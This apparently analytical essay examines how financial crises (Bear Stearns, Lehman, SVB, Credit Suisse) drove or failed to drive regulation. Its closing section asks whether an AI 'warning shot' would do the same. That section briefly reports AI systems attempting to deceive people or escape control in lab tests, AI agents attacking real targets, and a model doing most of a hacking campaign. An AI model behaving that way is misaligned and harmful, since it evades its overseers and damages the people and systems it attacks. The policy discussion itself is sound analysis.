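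The emergency behind the Fannie and Freddie request was also more visible. Investors already knew the companies were in trouble, so Paulson could point to their falling share prices. He could hardly do the same with Lehman. A public warning that an investment bank might soon fail would have been the best argument for the bill, but it could also have frightened away Lehman's lenders. When a member asked about the risk from Fannie and Freddie on 10 July, Paulson said it was unhelpful to speculate about any institution.

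TARP suggests that a large enough shock can make up for the lack of a draft, even a month before an election. But emergency funding is much easier to write into law than a permanent procedure for seizing private companies. Even after Lehman, the resolution authority took twenty-two months to pass, so the six months between Bear Stearns and Lehman were too short to show whether a shock the size of Bear Stearns would have been enough to pass it.

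Britain's experience suggests that the Bear Stearns episode might have been enough to prompt reform. When depositors ran on Northern Rock in September 2007, Britain had no special procedure for failing banks. In February 2008 Parliament took only days to pass temporary powers that let the government nationalise the lender. The government was already consulting on a permanent regime by then, so the failure of a single mortgage lender had been enough to start the process. But the permanent bill reached Parliament only after Lehman's collapse, and it became law a year after the temporary powers. Britain was also catching up with the United States, where the FDIC had held such powers over deposit-taking banks for decades.

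If a buyer had saved Lehman and the panic had faded, Congress would probably still have passed some way to close failing investment banks within a few years. The main people involved in both parties wanted one, and the Bear Stearns rescue had embarrassed them all. But the law would have been narrower. Bernanke's suggestion in July 2008 concerned securities firms. After AIG, the government also asked for power over other kinds of non-bank firms, which insurers and hedge funds would have fought harder without a recent disaster to answer for.

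It is less certain that the power would have helped in September 2008. In 2011 the FDIC estimated that Lehman's ordinary creditors would have recovered 97 cents on the dollar under the procedure Congress eventually created. But the FDIC would have run the liquidation itself, and its estimate assumed that it had time to plan and found a buyer for much of the firm. If Congress had passed the law in August 2008, the FDIC would have had only a few weeks to prepare.

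### Bair, Geithner and the shape of the law

In March 2009 Timothy Geithner, by then Treasury secretary, asked Congress for power to close failing financial firms that were not banks. News that AIG was paying large bonuses had just caused a public outcry. Frank warmly welcomed the proposal and President Obama hoped to convince Congress quickly (The Washington Times, 2009), but Congress took sixteen months to grant the power.

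Few legislators still doubted that there was a problem. That spring, a Senate hearing addressed firms considered too big to fail, the thirteenth hearing in a series since January. Its record begins with a list of nine firms that had failed or come close within fourteen months (U.S. Senate, 2010). Stern testified, five years after publishing his warning, as did Sheila Bair, the head of the FDIC.

Bair and Geithner disagreed about who should be in charge. The White House plan of June 2009 made the Fed the sole supervisor of the most important firms, with a council of regulators to advise it. Bair wanted a council with its own powers and an independent head. She pointed out that the Fed had failed to use the powers it already had, notably over mortgages. Geithner, who had run the New York Fed, thought one body had to be responsible and compared relying on a council to convening a committee to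 put out a fire. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he lost his temper with Bair and other regulators in a meeting at the end of July, complaining that they were undermining the plan. Both were also defending their institutions, since Bair's proposals would have strengthened the FDIC and Geithner's would have strengthened the Fed and the Treasury.

Congress divided the powers. It gave the FSOC the vote on which firms to designate, which was closer to what Bair wanted, but it made the Treasury secretary the council's chair and had the Fed supervise the designated firms. In November 2009 Dodd had proposed taking most bank supervision away from the Fed and creating a new agency for systemic risk. Anger at the Fed over the bailouts made this a serious possibility for a while.

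Bair also wanted large firms to pay into a fund in advance, so that the riskiest would contribute to the cost of their own failure, while the Treasury preferred to charge the industry afterwards. The House voted for a fund of up to $150 billion, and Dodd's bill included one of $50 billion. Republicans called it a bailout fund, and in May 2010 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to remove it. The industry got the outcome it preferred, helped by public anger at bailouts.

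Some critics rejected the whole approach, including House Republicans, who proposed a new chapter of the bankruptcy code that would have left failing firms to judges. In testimony published by the Cato Institute, the answer to whether the FDIC should have such powers over non-banks was an "emphatic and unequivocal" no. Bankruptcy courts follow settled rules and are harder for politicians to influence, but they work slowly and cannot lend a firm money to keep essential business running. Legislators who had watched the same crisis could reasonably disagree about which approach had the worse weaknesses.

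The resulting procedure, the Orderly Liquidation Authority, borrowed heavily from the exception of 1991:

1. Two-thirds of the Fed's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board recommend taking over the firm. Other regulators replace the FDIC in this vote for brokers and insurers.
2. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, decides whether the firm is failing and whether an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger financial stability.
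3. If the firm objects, a federal court has 24 hours to rule, and it can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds.
4. The FDIC takes control, removes the managers responsible, and sells or winds down the business. It can borrow from the Treasury to keep essential operations going.
5. Shareholders and creditors bear the losses. If the sale of assets does not repay the Treasury, the FDIC recovers the rest from creditors who received extra payments and then from other large financial firms.

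The Treasury's first draft would have let the government keep a failing firm alive, but the final law requires liquidation, as Bair had urged. Nobody had used the procedure by June 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or "Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (2015), so there was no direct evidence of how well it worked. The report also notes that Dodd-Frank narrowed some of the powers officials had used for rescues in 2008, which makes it more important that the new procedure works.

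### How the FSOC designates a firm

The FSOC has ten voting members: the heads of nine federal agencies and an independent insurance expert. A designation needs a two-thirds majority that includes the Treasury secretary, which means seven votes when every seat is filled. The council must consider ten factors listed by Congress, plus any others it thinks relevant. The listed factors include the firm's borrowing relative to its capital, its reliance on short-term funding, its ties to other large firms, its importance as a lender, and how closely another regulator already supervises it. Congress did not weight the factors, so two councils could reach opposite conclusions about the same firm.

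In 2012 the council adopted a numerical screen to decide which firms to examine. A firm needed at least $50 billion in assets and had to meet one of five other tests, such as having assets of more than fifteen times its equity. Lehman would have passed easily, with about $691 billion in assets and $22.5 billion in equity at the end of its 2007 financial year, a ratio of roughly 31 to 1. Passing the screen only started a review, in which the council studied the firm in more detail, told it of any proposed designation, and let it argue its case before the final vote. A designated firm can sue, and the council must review each designation every year.

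The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014, but all four later lost the designation. It has changed its procedure several times since 2012. Because the council chooses which firms to designate, it can also stop designating them, and because the Treasury secretary has a veto, a change of president may be enough to make that happen.

### How regulators score a global bank

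The international list of banks depends much less on judgement. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2019) sets out a method for comparing each bank with other large banks on a fixed set of indicators. There are now thirteen, in five categories that each count for a fifth of the score. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with €3 trillion of total exposures, in a sample with €100 trillion, would therefore score 300 for size. In categories with several indicators, the Committee averages the scores, giving two of the substitutability indicators half the weight of the others.

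An imaginary bank might score as follows.

| Category | What the indicators cover | Bank's share of the total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | All exposures, including those off the balance sheet | 3% | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; securities issued | 2.5% | 250 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of clients' assets, underwriting, trading | 9% | 900, capped at 500 |
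| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, hard-to-value assets, certain securities | 4% | 400 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 3.5% | 350 |

The bank's overall score is the average of the five scores, 360. That puts it in the third of five "buckets", with a surcharge of 2% of risk-weighted assets. If those assets are €1 trillion, the bank needs €20 billion of common equity on top of the €70 billion that Basel III already requires.

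Without the cap, the bank would score 440 and move up to a surcharge of 2.5%, or another €5 billion. Risk.net's analysis in *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges* found that the cap saved JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup from higher requirements. The cap is hard to justify on safety grounds, since other banks could not quickly replace one that dominates payments or safekeeping.

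The scores are also relative, so none would change if every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, even though the system would probably be more dangerous. The method therefore ranks banks better than it measures the danger they create together. Banks can also lower their scores by shrinking briefly before the reporting date (window-dressing). In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final changes to deal with this and opened a consultation on the whole method.

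The Financial Stability Board published its latest list of global systemically important banks on 25 November 2026. It has 29 banks, the same number as the first list in 2011. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that only two banks changed bucket from the year before. *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), from the outlet's Chinese edition, 第一财经, names many of the banks in each bucket.

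| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen banks, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, Mitsubishi UFJ and Wells Fargo |

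The Committee left the top bucket empty to discourage the largest banks from growing into it. A bank that moves up gets about a year to prepare. BNP Paribas, which rose from the second bucket to the third, must meet its 2% surcharge from January 2028 (BNP Paribas, 2026). Banks on the list also face closer supervision and must hold extra debt that can absorb losses if they fail (Financial Stability Board, *2025 list of global systemically important banks*, 2025).

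Countries can require more than the international surcharge. The Fed uses a second formula that gave JPMorgan Chase double the Basel figure, according to *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring* (Migliorato, 2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) proposed revisions to its surcharge rules in March 2026 and was preparing to finalise them at the start of December.

Regulators could have devised the G-SIB score before 2008. Andrew Crockett had suggested stricter rules for the most dangerous banks in 2000, and many of the indicators are figures that banks could have reported then. Agreement was difficult because each government would have had to accept higher costs for its own largest banks and say publicly that their failure could cause a global crisis. In calm times supervisors might have agreed on a private list for closer monitoring, but they agreed on a public list with a capital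 charge only after the G20's leaders, whose governments had just paid for the rescues, told them to deal with banks that were too big to fail.

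## Whether laws made in a crisis are worse, and whether they last

Roberta Romano agrees that crises bring regulation, but she thinks this is a bad thing. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* sets out her "iron law" in four steps. Congress acts during a crisis, before anyone knows much about its causes. It adopts ready-made proposals, which often fit the problem poorly. The resulting laws have flaws, partly because markets keep changing. The flaws then persist because so many people in the American system can block a correction.

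Two other law professors hold similar views. In a 2011 article, Stephen Bainbridge called Dodd-Frank's corporate governance rules "quack" regulation. Paul Mahoney argued in his 2015 book *Wasting a Crisis* that reformers since the 1930s had relied on weak evidence to blame markets.

### Legislating before the causes are known

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano starts from the premise that legislators want to be re-elected. During a crisis the press demands action, and legislators find it easier to explain voting for something than waiting, even if they suspect that nobody yet knows the right answer. Congress then needs legislative text quickly, and policy entrepreneurs already have some, which they may have written years earlier for a different purpose.

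Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It required independent audit committees, limited the services that auditors could sell to their clients, and made companies certify their internal controls. Reformers had wanted all of this for some time. She finds little evidence in academic research that such rules prevent bad audits, and they apparently made no difference to how well financial firms withstood the crisis of 2007–09.

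Dodd-Frank also has provisions like this. It authorised a rule, largely unrelated to the crash, to let shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. The Securities and Exchange Commission had worked on the idea for over a decade, but a court struck the rule down in 2011 because the commission had not adequately analysed its costs and benefits. Coffee concedes that the trading banned by the Volcker Rule did not cause the crash, but he thinks this hardly matters because every crash comes from somewhere unexpected. Law & Liberty calls the requirement to clear derivatives centrally "a solution to a non-problem" and predicts that the clearinghouses will need bailouts themselves.

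On the other hand, an old proposal can still fit the crisis. The requirement that lenders check whether borrowers can repay was one, and it dealt with one of the main causes. Critics have also had years to find an old proposal's faults, which weakens the complaint that Congress acted without thinking.

The Cato Institute's *Handicapping Financial Reform* argues more broadly that Dodd-Frank brought high costs and few benefits. For example, when regulators limited large banks' loans to heavily indebted companies, other lenders took over the business "dollar-for-dollar". This is a weakness of rules that cover only banks, but a law passed in a calm year could easily have the same gap, so the example is little evidence that crises are to blame.

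Romano also objects to how much Congress left to the agencies. Dodd-Frank called for 400 sets of rules and 87 studies, and by its first anniversary the agencies had missed 104 deadlines. Legislators may delegate because they get credit for acting and can blame an agency if the policy fails, or because it is a sensible way to act now and work out the details later. Romano finds the first explanation more convincing, but both could be true, even of the same legislator.

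She doesn't think experts do much better. In her view, Basel II, which supervisors wrote in calm times, failed badly in the 2008 crisis. That is a fair criticism of the Basel Committee, but it weakens the argument that crisis conditions make financial rules bad. So does the American law that exempted most over-the-counter derivatives in 2000. Congress attached it to a large spending bill during a calm period that December, and reversed much of it ten years later.

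### How hasty was Dodd-Frank?

Romano's later paper, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, reports that crisis-driven laws tend to come from Congresses with more liberal members and a large, united House majority that doesn't need votes from the other party. The majority's leaders often bring these bills to the floor under restrictive rules, which can keep out amendments that might have won, and members often vote along party lines. Many of the bills never get a legislative hearing. Important laws from ordinary times usually reach the House floor under open rules or by unanimous agreement.

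She infers that less scrutiny makes for worse laws. This is plausible, but the findings are about how Congress passed the laws and how much regulation followed, not how well the laws worked.

Dodd-Frank fits the pattern in the House. Democratic leaders decided which amendments members could vote on, and no Republican supported the bill in December 2009. The bill had been introduced only nine days earlier, but it mostly combined bills that Barney Frank's committee had already debated and amended that autumn, so the process was less rushed than the final bill's own history suggests.

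The Senate was slower and more open. Its hearings on the crisis began in early 2009, and senators spent about three weeks in the spring of 2010 debating the bill and voting on amendments. Some of these votes changed what became law, including one that removed the fund for failing firms. Members of both chambers then negotiated the final text in televised meetings over two weeks in June. Dodd-Frank became law sixteen months after Timothy Geithner asked Congress for a resolution authority. TARP took about two weeks, and Sarbanes-Oxley became law eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. The charge of haste therefore fits TARP much better than Dodd-Frank.

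Romano is on firmer ground about the causes. Congress passed Dodd-Frank six months before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its report on them.

If Congress had waited for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, it would probably have passed no law, or a much weaker one, because the report came out in January 2011, just after Republicans took control of the House. The commission's Democratic majority and its Republican members disagreed about the causes of the crisis, and scholars still do. Romano wants legislators to wait for "a consensus understanding" before they design a solution, but under that approach Congress still could not have responded to the 2008 crisis.

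Coffee adds that Congress and the agencies can fix a law's flaws later. He expects them to do so fairly quickly, because industry lobbyists have a strong incentive to point out costly mistakes. Sarbanes-Oxley required auditors to check a company's internal controls, which was expensive for small companies, and Coffee says the authorities quickly scaled back the requirement. Romano cites the same requirement as an example of slow correction, because Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms.

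Both describe the record accurately. The body that oversees auditors relaxed its standard within a few years, but the permanent exemption came only in 2010. Congress included it in Dodd-Frank, so one crisis law helped correct an earlier one.

### Laws that expire unless renewed

Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress could still act during the panic, but it would have to review the law once people understood more. She would also let agencies waive rules and test alternatives on a small scale, so that Congress had some evidence for its review.

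The problem with a sunset clause is that, by Olson's logic, it gives a law's organised opponents a large advantage, because they only have to block its renewal. If Dodd-Frank had been set to expire after five years, in July 2015, a Congress with Republican majorities in both chambers would have decided whether to renew it. President Obama could have vetoed a repeal, but he could not have made Congress pass a renewal. The banks might have accepted a renewal of the parts they had already paid to comply with, but they could have demanded large concessions in return.

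A required review without an expiry date would carry less of this risk, although Congress could ignore the results. Taub (2015), in *Regulating in the Light*, proposes hearings after a crisis to make better use of political entrepreneurs' energy. Almost the opposite of Romano, she starts from the view that reform was too slow. More than six years after the crisis began, she thought it had moved at "a glacial pace", with the top banks larger than before and still allowed to borrow too much. Someone who holds this view would think it a mistake to let laws lapse by default.

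### Do crisis laws pile up or wear away?

The two sides also disagree about what will happen after a law passes. Romano (2024), in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, describes a ratchet in which Congress adds each new law to the old ones and the rules grow more complex. Her evidence that this process rarely reverses includes the decades it took to repeal Glass-Steagall.

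Coffee expects a cycle that he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". First, agencies implement the law half-heartedly. Then enforcement weakens, and eventually Congress cuts back the law itself. In 2018 he thought Dodd-Frank was weakening unusually fast compared with the securities laws of the 1930s, which had stayed largely intact for about fifty years. He suggested that the villains of 2008 were harder to identify than those of 1929, and that the industry could now promise easier credit in return for looser rules. People hated bailouts, but few had an opinion on how large a bank should be before it faces stricter supervision.

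The table shows the main changes.

| Part of the reforms | What happened to it | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules for large banks | Raised the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, in stages, from 2018 | Congress |
| Designation of non-bank firms | Released the last of the four designated firms in October 2018 | FSOC and, for MetLife, a court |
| Volcker Rule | Exempted most small banks in 2018, then loosened the definitions in 2019 and 2020 | Congress, then the agencies |
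| Limits on bankers' bonuses | Drafted rules in 2011 and 2016 but never adopted them | The agencies |
| Consumer bureau | Cancelled its guidance on car loans in 2018 and cut its maximum funding by nearly half in 2025 | Congress |
| Extra leverage requirement for the largest banks | Loosened it in November 2025 | The agencies |
| Stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined recession | Decided in September 2026 to average results over two years | Federal Reserve |
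| Central clearing, resolution authority, checks on mortgage borrowers | Left the basic provisions in place | Nobody |

The 2018 law is the best test of what Congress itself would do. It passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31, including seventeen from the Democratic side. Many of its supporters thought the $50 billion threshold had caught too many ordinary regional banks, and Coffee agrees that it was probably too low. But he thinks the new $250 billion threshold may be too high, because Countrywide, the largest subprime lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion, but Coffee expected it to do so sparingly.

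The House had wanted to go much further and repeal the Volcker Rule, but the Senate would not agree. The need for sixty votes there, which had made Dodd-Frank so hard to pass, also made it hard to undo.

Non-bank designation weakened much faster, because weakening it didn't require a change in the law. GE Capital lost its designation in 2016 after selling most of its business, which was arguably a success, since regulators had wanted it to become less dangerous. MetLife won in court the same year, when a judge faulted the council for ignoring the costs of designation. The council voted to release AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, under a president who had promised to cut regulation. It then made new designations harder in 2019, made them easier again in 2023, and revisited the procedure in 2026.

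The rule on bankers' bonuses is Coffee's clearest example. Dodd-Frank required regulators to discourage pay that rewarded dangerous risks. The 2011 draft let boards decide which employees below the top executives it would cover. The industry objected even to this, and the agencies did not finish the rule under Obama or afterwards.

Romano is mostly right that statutes last, but Coffee is mostly right that reforms weaken when they depend on an agency. It takes a broad coalition to repeal a law, while new appointees can rewrite a rule or simply stop using a power. Basel III is especially easy to weaken this way because American regulators put most of it into effect through their own rules. Congress could pass a law as large as Dodd-Frank by leaving the details to agencies, in 400 sets of rules, but this also let later presidents weaken it without asking Congress.

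Olson's logic would predict even more erosion than this. Ziegler and Woolley found that small advocacy groups did surprisingly well against the industry in the years after the law passed, when lobbyists should have faced little opposition. Groups such as Americans for Financial Reform and Better Markets sent agencies detailed comments on proposed rules and publicised attempts to weaken them. They could not stop the 2018 law, but they probably helped to keep it narrower than the House wanted.

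In *Fifty Shades of Green*, Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2017) combined all the main forms of political spending and compared the total with House votes on measures to weaken Dodd-Frank. Democrats who had received more from the financial industry were more likely to break with their party and support these measures. The researchers tried to control for other influences, but it is hard to rule out that the industry gave more to members who already agreed with it.

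### The last part of Basel III

The 2010 agreement left some work unfinished, mainly on how banks calculate the risk of their assets. The Basel Committee published the remaining standards in December 2017 and January 2019. American regulators first proposed to adopt them in July 2023 and had not finished doing so by early December 2026.

In between, the proposal changed from raising capital requirements to lowering them. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) puts the original estimated increase at 16% for the affected banks. Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, puts it at 19% for the largest banks. Banks campaigned fiercely against the increase, arguing that it would make loans more expensive. In 2024 the Fed's head of supervision, Michael Barr, offered a milder version with a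 9% increase for the American G-SIBs, but regulators finished neither version.

After Donald Trump returned to office, the agencies drew up new proposals, which they released in March 2026. Combined with the changes to stress tests, these would cut common equity requirements by 4.8% for the biggest banks. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) reports cuts of 5.2% for midsize banks and 7.8% for smaller ones. A large bank that must now hold $100 billion of common equity would have needed about $119 billion under the 2023 plan and $109 billion under the 2024 one, and would need about $95 billion under the 2026 package. These figures are based on averages, and the estimates do not cover exactly the same changes.

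The Basel part of the package would slightly raise requirements for banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, but the other parts produce an overall cut. One adjusts the G-SIB surcharge for economic growth, so that a bank can grow along with the economy without needing proportionally more capital. Another changes the stress tests. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board approved this change by 6 votes to 1.

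On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, told Congress that she expected a final vote on the Basel rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

It is hard to say whether this is erosion or sensible correction. Banks would still have substantially more capital than before the crisis, as the agencies point out in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). A cut of about 5% is small compared with the rise from 2% to 7% under Basel III. The agencies' economic analysis of the Basel proposal is also 150 pages long, about ten times the length of the 2023 analysis, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026). Romano has long called for regulators to weigh costs in this way.

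But several changes in the same direction can add up. The credit-rating firm Fitch warned that gradual easing of stress tests, leverage rules and capital requirements could reduce banks' buffers over some years. Barr, who stayed on the board, voted against the proposals in March and called the cuts "unnecessary and unwise". Jeremy Kress, a former Fed lawyer, expects larger reductions in practice once banks adjust their business to the new rules. The overall direction of the changes fits Coffee's prediction, but after sixteen years banks still hold most of the extra capital.

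The form of the package fits Romano's prediction better. Sullivan & Cromwell count more than 1,800 pages of proposals, mostly to lighten or simplify requirements. The rules can become looser and more complicated at the same time, so the two predictions conflict less than they seem to.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 the reforms faced their first serious test from failing banks. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, and Congress had exempted banks of that size from the strictest rules in 2018. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and First Republic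 failed in May. These were three of the four largest bank failures in American history.

The Fed's own review, which Barr led, blamed the bank's managers first and then supervisors who saw the problems but acted too slowly. It also found that the looser rules after the 2018 law, and a general shift towards lighter supervision, had made matters worse. Stricter liquidity rules would probably have made the bank hold more cash or easily sold bonds. But stress tests might not have helped much, because the Fed's main scenario in 2022 assumed falling interest rates.

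Congress held hearings but passed no major law in response. Some Democrats introduced a bill to reverse the 2018 changes, but it did not advance. In June 2023 the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for a much narrower bill that would have let regulators take back pay from executives of failed banks, but the full Senate never voted on it.

The rescue helps explain why. The FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury used the systemic-risk exception to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, and charged the cost to other banks. The panic faded within a couple of months, and so did the pressure for reform, as it had after Long-Term Capital Management and Bear Stearns. Republicans also controlled the House, so a law like Dodd-Frank would have been very unlikely even if the public had been angrier.

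Regulators did respond at first. Their capital plan of July 2023, four months after the failures, required more large banks to count unrealised losses on some of their bonds against their capital. Silicon Valley Bank had not had to do this, so it looked healthier than it was. The 2026 proposals keep this requirement, the most direct lesson of the failure, with a five-year transition. The rest of the 2023 plan did not survive the change of government.

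The Fed has also changed how it supervises banks. According to *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (证券时报, 2026), a report by the consultancy Starling found that splitting authority between the Fed's board and its regional banks had weakened supervision, and Bowman responded by making individuals accountable for decisions that committees used to make. At the same time, regulators let banks with less than $6 billion in assets go eighteen months between examinations, up from a limit of $3 billion. Three large bank failures therefore led to some repairs but did not stop the general move towards lighter rules.

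### Credit Suisse

Nine days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse was a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and had a plan for its orderly failure, as the post-2008 reforms required. The authorities did not use it because they feared it would set off a wider crisis. This supports the critics who say the reforms did not solve the too-big-to-fail problem.

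The political response was much stronger than in the United States. In April 2023 the National Council, one of the two chambers of parliament, voted against the government's financial guarantees for the deal, although the vote could not undo them. Parliament then set up an inquiry, which reported in December 2024. The government proposed its main capital reform only after that. Romano would presumably approve of this order, and the long wait did not end the reform effort.

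The government's proposal would require Swiss parent banks to back the full value of their foreign subsidiaries with common equity, so that a subsidiary's losses could not reach the rest of the bank. Suppose a parent has paid for a subsidiary worth 100 with 50 of its own common equity and 50 of debt. If the subsidiary becomes worthless, the parent loses 50 more than the equity it had set aside, and it may fail too.

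UBS fought hard against this, and at first seemed to be succeeding. A committee of one parliamentary chamber favoured letting it meet part of the requirement with AT1 bonds, whose holders can lose their money when a bank is in trouble (Swissinfo, *UBS scores interim win on capital buffer rules*, 2026). The bank's chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, called the use of these bonds "bearable" (Swissinfo, *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote*, 2026). But on 23 September 2026 the other chamber, the Council of States, voted by 29 to 16 to require 90% in common equity (APA, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). UBS estimates that this would add about $16 billion to the common equity it needs (EconoTimes, *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*, 2026).

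On 24 November the National Council's economic committee also backed 90% (*Lex UBS* (2026)). The bill still needed the approval of the full chamber.

Three and a half years is a long time for a focusing event to keep its effect. One explanation comes from Coffee, who compares the United States and the European Union and argues that both reform and its reversal go more slowly where no single party can take control. Switzerland is not in the EU, but its main parties share power in a permanent coalition, so an election there rarely changes the direction of financial policy.

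Size probably matters more. UBS's balance sheet is now nearly twice the annual output of the Swiss economy, and Switzerland has no other bank that could take it over. Swiss voters can easily see that they might have to pay for the next rescue, while few Americans had reason to think that about a regional bank in California. UBS also has few natural allies, because the new rule would cost it far more than it would cost other Swiss banks.

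The Swiss case therefore weakens the claim that only a general financial collapse can produce strict capital rules. Only Credit Suisse failed, and the authorities contained the damage, yet both the Council of States and the National Council's committee backed a costly rule over UBS's objections. But Credit Suisse was one of two global banks in a small country, so its failure was a much larger shock for Switzerland than Silicon Valley Bank's was for the United States.

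## The argument for and against waiting for an AI warning shot

Bank failures in March 2023 pushed Switzerland towards much stricter capital rules, but Congress passed no major law in response to the US failures that month. It is similarly uncertain whether an AI warning shot would lead to regulation.

A warning shot is supposed to fall short of catastrophe, so Lehman's collapse doesn't count as one. Dodd-Frank, which followed it, therefore doesn't show that a warning shot would lead to reform. The closest American examples of a warning shot are the near-failures of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and Bear Stearns in March 2008, and Congress did not deal with the problems they exposed until after Lehman failed. Northern Rock and Credit Suisse suggest, though, that a smaller shock can be enough to prompt reform in other countries.

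### The case for preparing for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that AI rules may need a crisis. It considers binding international rules close to impossible at present. The United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Most other countries care more about getting the technology than about restricting it. Companies also far outspend regulators. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, while one industry estimate puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026 alone.

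A crisis could break this deadlock by making it worse to do nothing than to cooperate. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they call their approach "second-best". They compare three past crises to see what made the responses work.

The 2008 crisis is their example of success. They attribute the reforms to four conditions: every major economy suffered at once, people understood the cause, the necessary institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. COVID-19 is their main example of failure. It killed far more people, but governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and built little that would help them cooperate next time. The third case is WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Britain reorganised its handling of cyber emergencies afterwards, but little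 changed internationally, because no institution had the job of responding.

Two of the four conditions fit 2008 only loosely. Bankers and regulators understood how panic spread from one firm to another, but members of Congress disagreed about what had caused the crisis, as did members of the official inquiry. Authority was more concentrated in the rescues than in the reforms, since the Fed could lend to AIG overnight, whereas Dodd-Frank needed sixty votes in the Senate. Canada and Australia are exceptions to the first condition, because they adopted Basel III although none of their large banks had failed. With one clear success among three cases, it is hard to know which conditions mattered.

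The recommendations depend less on the exact history. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties to adopt quickly after a crisis. Negotiators would first agree on a treaty's scope, its main obligations and a general approach to managing compliance. They would write it in separable parts so that governments could choose those that suited the crisis, and existing bodies would enforce it where possible. The most contentious questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty a country gives up, could wait until governments were ready to approve the text.

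Their example of such a draft is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. American officials had a complete draft years before other governments were willing to agree. This is good evidence that drafts are useful, but it also suggests that patient negotiation sometimes works without a disaster, since none preceded the agreement.

A treaty draft that leaves the hardest questions open could also sit unused for decades, as the Basel Committee's 1987 outline of a liquidity standard did. Such a draft would still save some work in an emergency.

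Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend emergency powers that take effect automatically under certain conditions, such as the power to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict its operations. They want national AI safety institutes, most of which now do research and testing, to have a formal role in responding to a crisis. They base the idea of automatic triggers on the scoring of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), but supervisors agreed on the scoring thresholds only after the crash. Legislators would have to create an AI trigger before a crisis, which is harder.

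### Why a warning might persuade nobody

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI, expect warnings to be unclear. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Early attempts by AI systems to deceive people or escape control are likely to look clumsy. Each new attempt is a little more capable than the last but is no longer news, so people get used to them.

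When they wrote this in August 2025, their examples of attempted escapes came from artificial laboratory tests. AI agents have since attacked real targets outside their tests, so critics can no longer dismiss all such behaviour as a laboratory artefact. The broader point still holds, because people can always read an incident that does little harm as reassuring, as many did after the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management.

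Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a clear disaster would probably draw attention to the wrong problem. If a terrorist used an AI system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the danger was bad people, and that the world now needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, companies could say that a smarter system would have noticed.

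Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own model had done most of the hacking. It then argued that the model's hacking abilities also made it crucial for cyber defence. That may well be true, but it means evidence of danger can become a reason to build more capable systems.

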